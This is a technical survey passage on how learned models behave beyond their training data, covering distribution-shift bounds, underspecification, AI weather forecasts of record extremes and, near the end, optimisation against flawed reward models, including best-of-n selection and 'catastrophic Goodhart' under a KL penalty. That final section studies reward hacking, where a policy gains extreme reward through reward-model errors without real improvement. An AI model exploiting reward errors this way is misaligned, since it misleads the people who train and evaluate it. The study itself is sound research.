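Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 12 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$. A neural network fitted to the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ had a relative error of 0.3% there and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. An identical network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$ had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Using those inputs amounts to assuming that the pattern repeats. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error outside the interval would have been 99.8%.

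These two functions are only nearly equal on the interval, so enough precise data can tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues calculate a limit on how reliably a given amount of data can do this. Suppose two candidate functions have a root-mean-square difference of $\varepsilon$ over the training distribution, and each of $n$ observations carries normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no procedure that uses only these observations can guarantee picking the right function with probability above $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, the limit is 52% for 100 observations, 69% for 10,000, and nearly 100% for a million. If the functions agree exactly on the training distribution, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the limit is 50% for any amount of data.

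Common methods can choose the wrong model even when the data are sufficient to choose the right one. In 300 trials with the sine function, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between periodic and polynomial inputs. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores candidate models on it. It chose the periodic inputs 81% of the time. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just beyond the training data led to the periodic inputs every time. This second method needs some data from outside the training range, and candidates that agree on the strip may still diverge further out.

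### When new inputs overlap the old

A test result does carry over if the new inputs are of kinds that the old distribution already contained, in not too different proportions. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the old and new input distributions, and suppose $q(x)\le B\,p(x)$ for every input. Suppose too that the correct answer to each input stays the same, an assumption called covariate shift. If $h(x)$ is the per-input failure probability and $e$ the failure rate on the old distribution, the new failure rate is

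$$\int h(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int h(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx\;\le\;B\int h(x)\,p(x)\,dx=Be.$$

For example, suppose a diagnostic model fails on 0.1% of patients at one hospital, and no kind of patient is more than five times as common at a second hospital. The model then fails on at most 0.5% of patients at the second hospital, and it reaches that rate only if all its failures are on kinds of patients that are five times as common there.

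*Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gives the same one-line proof for squared error. The proof also works for the probability that an error exceeds any size $t$, so $S_Q(t)\le B\,S_P(t)$, where $P$ is the old distribution. A shift with a bounded density ratio therefore can't make a light tail heavy or lower a tail index.

However, $B$ is often enormous or infinite. For example, the density ratio of two normal distributions with the same variance and different means has no maximum. The worst case is still easy to calculate. It occurs when the failures are the inputs furthest in the direction of the shift. A failure rate of 0.1% can rise to 1.8% if the mean moves by one standard deviation, 14% if it moves by two and 46% if it moves by three. Small changes in many features add up. If each of 1,000 independent features moves by a tenth of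 a standard deviation, the total distance is about 3.2 standard deviations and the failure rate can reach 53%. Real failures are unlikely to line up with a shift this closely by chance, but an optimiser that searches for a model's errors can cause this.

### When there is no overlap

If the old inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the new ones between 1 and 2, the new failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the old one was. If the old distribution covers only some of the new inputs, the bound becomes $Be+s$, where $s$ is the share it doesn't cover. If 2% of the second hospital's patients were of entirely new kinds, the limit of 0.5% would rise to 2.5%.

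Further assumptions can restore a bound. If both the model and the correct function are known to be straight lines, their difference is also a straight line, and its mean square between 1 and 2 is at most 13.9 times its mean square between 0 and 1. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for polynomials of limited degree. It can hold even when the two distributions have no inputs in common. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees for neural networks, assuming that the target function is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. These guarantees depend on which region the new inputs come from, not on how they are distributed within it.

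Such bounds do not extend to neural networks in general. Kalavasis and colleagues fitted a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer network to a smooth wave pattern on a small rectangle. The polynomial continued the pattern over a significant part of the surrounding area, while the network failed completely outside the rectangle.

### Inputs with no correct answer

Some unfamiliar inputs have no correct answer. If a model that sorts photographs of handwritten digits receives an image of random noise, none of its ten labels is right, so the difference between its output and the correct value is undefined under any input distribution. Measuring failure then requires a new criterion, and one option is to count any confident answer as a failure, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) in effect did with noise images in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training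 data*. The failure rate is then defined, but it depends on the chosen confidence threshold and the kind of noise tested.

### What ReLU networks do far from the data

How a model extrapolates depends largely on its construction, and this dependence is best understood for ReLU networks. Their basic unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. Hein and colleagues show that a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it, so the output changes at a constant rate from then on.

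This argument does not show how far away the outputs become nearly linear. Xu and colleagues found that just outside the training range, straight lines already accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' outputs along each direction. They also proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin, but only for two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps.

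A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true function is close to linear along each direction. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered all directions. They did much worse if some features in that data were always positive or never varied.

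Whether errors on unfamiliar inputs are heavy-tailed can depend on how those inputs are distributed. Suppose a network fits $x^2$ perfectly up to $x=1$ and then continues along the tangent, $2x-1$. Its error beyond that point is $(x-1)^2$, which is 81 at $x=10$ and 9,801 at $x=100$. If the new inputs lie between 1 and 10, no error exceeds 81. If they follow a power law with tail index 3, the errors have a power-law tail with index 1.5, so their variance is infinite.

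Smooth alternatives to ReLU differ in how they extrapolate. The tanh network that Aguilar and colleagues fitted to the sine function levelled off outside the interval. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements in which a GELU network diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

Linear growth also affects classifiers, which usually compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities. With two classes, if one score leads the other by $d$, its class gets probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Far from the data, the lead grows linearly with distance and the probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of classes along almost every direction, provided that no two classes' scores change in exactly the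 same way. If the favoured class is wrong, the logarithmic loss grows in proportion to the distance.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot increase indefinitely. It also does not hold for every kind of model. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored training examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to ordinary networks and proves that confidence in the original classes then stays limited.

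### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details of the procedure then determine which model it returns.

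Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.1 per day, the share of the population infected at the peak could be about 30% (with $D=20$ and $\beta=0.15$) or about 0.4% (with $D=1$ and $\beta=1.1$). Both versions fit the early data equally well, so the forecast depends on the value of $D$ from which the fitting algorithm happened to start.

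D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. All 30 started from the same model, which had already been trained on a far bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

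| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a copy's accuracy on standard images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the differences between copies, so most of the loss was common to all of them. Underspecification explains why a developer can't tell which copy will do better on altered images, but not why they all do badly.

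The effect also occurs in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in how the last stage of training started. The probabilities from two of them were equally reliable for images from four familiar camera types, but differed markedly in reliability for a fifth type that was absent from the training data. The effect occurs in simple linear models too. Across 1,000 that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, the correlation between accuracy on British participants and accuracy on non-British participants was only 0.14.

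Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found an even larger contrast in a recent speech-recognition model. They adapted it six times to 460 hours of clean recordings, changing only the seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The version with the best score on the familiar speech had the worst score on Common Voice. Adapting the model to 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence on differences between demographic groups, but did not remove it. With only clean recordings, that influence was larger at 460 hours than at 100.

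### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

A developer often has plenty of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, such as scans from a new hospital without diagnoses. Domain adaptation is the attempt to build a model for the new distribution from these inputs and labelled examples from the old one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show limits on what it can guarantee.

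An example is a row of closely spaced points, numbered in order. The old distribution contains only the odd points, all labelled 0, and the new distribution contains only the even points, whose labels are unknown. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both distributions, so they are almost identical by one common measure. But the even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The learner's data are the same in both cases, and any model it produces has error rates in the two cases that add up to 1. In at least one case, the model therefore has an error rate of at least ½ with probability at least ½. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm cannot change this.

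Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions: covariate shift, similarity between the two input distributions, and the existence of a model in the class that does well on both distributions. The last two together are enough for successful adaptation, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. Without labels from the new distribution, nobody can check whether the class contains such a model.

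The popular remedy of reweighting the training examples to resemble the new inputs does not avoid the problem. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with the same training data but opposite correct answers on the new inputs. Reweighting drives the error rate towards 0 on one task and towards 1 on the other, and ordinary fitting does the reverse.

Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also show that in some settings unlabelled inputs can replace most of the labelled examples.

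These results describe the worst case, which may be rare. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of old inputs, new inputs and correct labels. The best learner then picks the most probable label for each new input, given the data. If that label's probability is 90% for every new input, the lowest achievable error rate is 10%. This is more useful than knowing only that anything could happen, but the 90% depends partly on the prior, which the training data can't confirm for inputs they don't cover.

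### What constrains extrapolation in practice

Data alone do not determine a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but that behaviour is not arbitrary. The architecture, the training algorithm, earlier training on broad data and built-in scientific knowledge all narrow the possibilities, often helpfully.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with various kinds of distribution shift. The more easily a separate classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the models' predictions came to a constant. This constant was close to the best single prediction possible without seeing the input, such as the overall frequency of each class. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that don't depend on the input dominated the output.

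This is consistent with the theorem about growing confidence, because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly used rotated, noisy or restyled images with bounded pixel values. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model. A cautious constant can still be badly wrong. If the correct values in training averaged 20 and the correct value for an unfamiliar input is 200, a model that falls back on the average has an error of 180. A version of this problem occurs in weather models when conditions go beyond their training records.

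Broad pretraining can help a lot. On pixelated images, BiT was almost three times as accurate as ResNet-50, though it was also a larger network. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine data to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, and its error outside the interval was 8.9%, compared with 156% for the network trained from scratch. On the polynomial data, TimesFM still predicted a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%. Its pretraining had biased it toward repeating patterns, which suited only the sine data.

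Building known physics into a model can also keep it accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models of orbital period to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. An ordinary network's error rose from 7% on the inner planets to 79% on the outer ones. A linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass, the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of about 4% on both groups. A network that received the same logarithms still had an error of 61% on the outer planets, so the model needed to extrapolate linearly as well as have suitable inputs.

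Building partly correct knowledge into a model can increase its errors. In an artificial task with four interacting periodic variables, marking only some of them as periodic gave larger errors on new inputs than marking none. In another version, setting the frequency 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than the correct frequency on familiar inputs, but an error about 30 times larger on unfamiliar inputs, so a developer choosing between the two by test score would have picked the model with the wrong frequency.

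### Heavy tails and shifts in a failure log

A log of a model's errors in use might contain thousands of small errors and a few enormous ones. This pattern could come from heavy-tailed errors on familiar inputs or from occasional unfamiliar inputs, and the two causes call for different responses.

Suppose a log of 10,000 runs contains 20 severe failures. All the inputs may come from the training distribution, with the model failing severely on 0.2% of them. Or 1% of the inputs may be unfamiliar, meaning they come from outside that distribution, with the model failing severely on 19% of these and 0.01% of the rest. The expected number of failures is about 20 in both cases. If the share of unfamiliar inputs then grows to 10%, the overall failure rate in the second case rises to about 1.9%, whereas a heavy tail on an unchanging input distribution would leave it at 0.2%.

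New tests can distinguish between the explanations. Another 10,000 inputs from the training distribution should produce about 20 severe failures if the heavy tail is the cause, and about one if the shift is. More tests like this gradually reveal a heavy tail, but they provide no information about failures on inputs outside the training distribution. For those inputs, a developer needs labelled examples from the new distribution, a justified assumption about how the model extrapolates, or a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and withhold an answer.

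The log may help if it records inputs as well as errors. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a rise in average loss into three parts, which come from hard but familiar inputs becoming more common, changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. A density-ratio bound can cover the first part but not the second, because it assumes that correct answers stay the same.

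The third part includes both rare inputs and absent ones, and this is where heavy tails and shifts are hardest to distinguish. A kind of input that makes up one in ten million of the training distribution will probably be missing from a million training examples, so it is as unfamiliar to the model as an input from a new distribution. Statistically, though, it still belongs to the training distribution, and a large enough random test would include it at its true frequency.

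## Record-breaking weather as a test of extrapolation

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers can test learned models beyond their past examples thousands of times a year. A record temperature is by definition more extreme than anything in the archive for that place and season. Researchers know the actual temperature within days and can compare the learned model's forecast with one from a physics-based model. Even so, two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which kind of model forecasts records better. They disagree largely about what a single forecast represents.

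### Better on average, worse on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. A temperature or wind speed in a test year counted as a record if it was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 in the same calendar month and the same cell of a grid with a spacing of about 28 km. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

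Over all of 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). All but Pangu-Weather also did better for temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smaller root mean squared error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. Heat records made up about 0.09% of the land temperatures in the 2020 test, so even large errors on them hardly affect the overall average.

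The AI models typically forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and this bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast roughly the right number.

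If forecasts are scored only on days when extreme heat occurred, a model that always predicts extreme heat will score well. Because of this known flaw, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, though this comparison included far fewer cases.

### Squared error and the conditional mean

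Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison with HRES is not like for like. Deterministic AI weather models, which give one forecast for each starting state, learn by minimising squared error. If $Y$ is a future temperature and $x$ the current weather, the expected squared error of a forecast $c$ is

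$$\operatorname{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\mid x\big]=\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid x]+\big(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid x]-c\big)^2 .$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=\operatorname{E}[Y\mid x]$. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the conditional mean, the average of everything that could follow from $x$. If there is a 70% chance of 30°C and a 30% chance of 40°C, the best forecast is 33°C, even though that temperature will not occur. HRES instead computes one possible outcome, which could be 40°C.

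Even a perfect conditional-mean forecast falls short of record temperatures on average. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed, we measure them in standard deviations from their long-run average, and the current weather determines a share $r$ of their variance. On days when the temperature turns out to be $y$, perfect forecasts average $ry$, so they fall short by $(1-r)y$. With $r=0.9$, the average shortfall is 0.3 standard deviations when $y=3$ and 0.5 when $y=5$. This bias grows linearly even though the forecasts have no cap, so the linear growth that Zhang and colleagues found is not by itself evidence of a cap. The slope is more informative, because each extra degree of heat would add a full degree of bias under a hard cap but only $1-r$ of a degree for a perfect forecast.

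This explains why the AI forecasts were too mild, but not why HRES beat them. Suppose HRES drew an outcome at random from the correct distribution given $x$. The draw would be independent of the actual outcome given $x$, so on record days it would fall short by the same average amount as the conditional mean. Its squared error would be larger because the draw adds randomness, so a perfect conditional mean would beat such a forecast even on records.

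HRES scored better, so either the AI forecasts missed the true conditional mean or HRES had another advantage. Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own starting states (HRES-fc0), so local detail common to both may have helped it. However, HRES also scored better than versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that they tested against the same data. Its advantage was largest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and a conditional mean should differ little from a good single run. The squared-error objection therefore weakens the evidence for an extrapolation failure but doesn't eliminate it.

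### Comparing ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen (56 members) and WeatherNext 2 (64 members), against ECMWF's physical ensemble (50 members) on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the physical ensemble with a statistical correction that assumes a normal distribution. Records were again values outside the 1979–2017 range, now for the same place, month and hour of day.

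| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | 1.48 | baseline |
| Physical, with normal correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The first column of figures gives ranges over lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and the other columns are for 72 hours. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if not). The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the physical ensemble, without forecasting many more records than occurred.

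The result depends partly on which dataset is used as the truth. In 2022, HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The figures above use HRES-fc0, which resolves mountains and coasts in more detail. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time, and the AI ensembles did better at noon. GenCast, a version of WeatherGen trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physical ensemble when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0.

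The AI ensembles did better than the physical ensemble when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were still higher than every forecast in each AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

This is good evidence that the AI ensembles gave better warnings of record heat in 2022 than that year's physical ensemble. It covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say that it does not rule out problems with extrapolation. A model can extrapolate imperfectly and still outperform one with larger errors. A model can also forecast a heatwave from the weather a few days earlier without correctly estimating how often such heatwaves occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize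 Extreme Weather*, found that an AI model trained on 100 simulated years gave wrong heatwave frequencies even on a timescale of decades.

### A normal tail that was too heavy

The normal correction in the table replaces the physical ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are adjusted versions of the ensemble's own. Wessel and colleagues fitted the adjustments to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time. The corrected forecasts unexpectedly predicted about 1.4 times as many records in 2022 as occurred. For the hottest 10% of historical conditions, a much less extreme threshold, they predicted only about 1.1 times as many cases as occurred.

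Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution's tail is too heavy for record temperatures. A normal distribution gives some probability to every temperature, however high, so it overstates the chance of extremes if the real tail falls faster or has an upper limit. For example, values from a uniform distribution never exceed the mean by more than 1.73 standard deviations, but about 4% of values from a normal distribution with the same variance do. The corrected ensemble's spread was about right on average, which supports this explanation, but a variance too large specifically in hot weather could have had the same effect.

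If the tail is the cause, replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one would make the forecasts worse. The share of missed records is also a poor measure on its own. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, partly because it predicted too many records.

### How unfamiliar the records are

A local record may still resemble weather in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues count a case as out-of-distribution if one variable lies outside its past range for that place and month, but the same temperature may be common a few hundred kilometres away, or in the same place a month later. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have had local precedents in its training data.

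Many records would occur even if the climate did not change. If 40 years are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution, the last has a 1 in 40 chance of containing the highest value. Over the study's 244,450 land cells and 12 months, that would give about 73,000 new monthly highs in one year, all of them rare draws from the training distribution. But the climate is warming, and 2020 had about five heat records for every cold one, so the test combines such rare draws with a shift in the distribution itself.

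Removing extremes from the training data gives a more controlled test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with the AI weather model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower central pressure, so they removed the 25% of training samples with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals. This roughly eliminated storms of Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale. For comparison, they also trained the model on the full data and on a dataset of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

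The models trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the models trained without them, intensification slowed sharply at around 988 hPa, and pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in training, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. All versions used the same training method, so a tendency to predict the conditional mean cannot explain the difference. They also scored similarly on global weather and weaker cyclones, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

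FourCastNet did better when its training data still included strong storms from other oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model still forecast intensification for every test storm in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures stayed in the training data throughout, but they did not help. Wind and pressure are related differently in those storms, so training on storms helped only if they were similar, whichever ocean they came from.

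*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storm in April 2024 dropped an average of 60 mm of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The previous maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm, but the data included similar storms in other regions with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm well.

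To test whether those storms mattered, the researchers capped their rainfall at 30 mm and trained GraphCast further on the altered data, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, though it still predicted the surrounding winds and pressures well. GraphCast had therefore relied on examples of heavy rain elsewhere. However, capping the rainfall is harsher than withholding the storms, because it removes the evidence of heavy rain and also teaches the model a false limit.

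GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm for five other storms that brought more than 90 mm of rain, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The networks' tendency to smooth out fine detail probably contributed to these low forecasts. Predicting the conditional mean may also have contributed, because it spreads rain over all the places where it could fall and so lowers the peak.

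### Cyclone position and cyclone strength

Newer AI models are better at predicting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. It scored positions only for storms that enough ensemble members reproduced, which left 106 from 2021–2023 and 41 from 2025. GenCast gave better position forecasts than the physical ensemble for 68% of the earlier storms, and WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the study) did so for about 90% of the later ones.

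WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times in 2025, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of the AI ensembles was also miscalibrated. The study included only storms that had formed, so it did not measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never appeared.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) attributes weak winds in forecasts to coarse training data, which understate a cyclone's peak winds. Even a model that reproduced such data perfectly would forecast storms that were too weak, so weak winds do not necessarily indicate a failure to extrapolate. Alet and colleagues trained a new model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on both gridded weather data and observations of nearly 5,000 cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024,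 its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength more accurately than a specialised American regional model. Neither cyclone study isolates storms stronger than any in the training data, so it is still unknown whether the newer models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

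## When an optimiser searches for a model's errors

Some learned models are used in searches. A program generates many candidates, the model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate whose score is too high is more likely to be kept, so errors that are rare among all the candidates can be common among those kept. In weather forecasting, by contrast, the model's errors don't affect which heatwaves and cyclones occur.

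*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model answers a question in one of three ways, and a flawed reward model scores the answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, returns C whenever C appears at least once. The chance of this is $1-0.98^n$, or 2% for one sample, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, because selection prefers A to B, but then falls to 0.47 with 100. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

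### Selection with light and heavy tails

Write the score, or proxy, as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. Suppose half of all outputs are good ($V=1$) and half are bad ($V=0$), and the errors are independent of $V$, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a program keeps only outputs that score above $t$, the share of good ones among them is

$$\frac{S(t-1)}{S(t-1)+S(t)},$$

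where $S$ is the survival function of the error. The table compares normal errors with errors from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance.

| Threshold $t$ | Good outputs, normal errors | Good outputs, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 81% |
| 2 | 87% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 60% |

To score above 10, a good output needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. With normal errors, the larger error is about 15,000 times rarer, so nearly every output scoring above 10 is good. With t-distributed errors, it is only 1.5 times rarer, so a very high score is weak evidence of quality.

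In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for cases where true values have a maximum and errors are independent. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ selection approaches the maximum if errors are normal, levels off below it if they have exponential tails, and returns to the unselected average under common heavy-tailed distributions. This decline can start late; in simulations with up to 512 candidates, it was clear for t-distributed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom but had not begun at 30 degrees of freedom.

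### Catastrophic Goodhart

Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains it to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model before this training, because the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

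$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same and large if $P$ often produces outputs that $Q$ almost never does. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ (a distribution of outputs) that maximises $\operatorname{E}_\pi[U]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Their first theorem is that if $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)<\varepsilon$.

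The proof constructs $P$. Shift $Q$ so that its mean is zero, pick a high threshold $t$, and scale up the part of $Q$ above $t$ until it has total probability $c/t$. All those values exceed $t$, so the mean rises to about $c$ or more. For large $t$ the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{S(t)} .$$

Because $Q$ is heavy-tailed, $S(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$. The divergence then falls below $ac$, and since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

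For example, a power law with tail index 3 that starts at 1 has a mean of 1.5. Raising the probability of values above a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases the mean to 16.5, with a divergence of only 0.0003 from the original distribution. Raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1.5 to 16.5 requires a divergence of at least 7.6.

For a light-tailed distribution, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, which returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. So if the true value is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average reward, almost no divergence from the base model, and a true value no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extreme reward.

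The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case the true value may improve. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the result, objected that rewards large enough to reshape a model would stand out as outliers during training. An author agreed, but worried that future training methods might be harder to observe.

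If $X$ and $V$ are instead light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. That policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, so the distributions of $V$ and $X$ shift separately and the error doesn't hold back the true value. (Strictly, this requires an error tail that falls faster than every exponential. With an exactly exponential tail, no best policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.)

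Two more theorems replace the penalty with a threshold, keeping only outputs with $U\ge t$:

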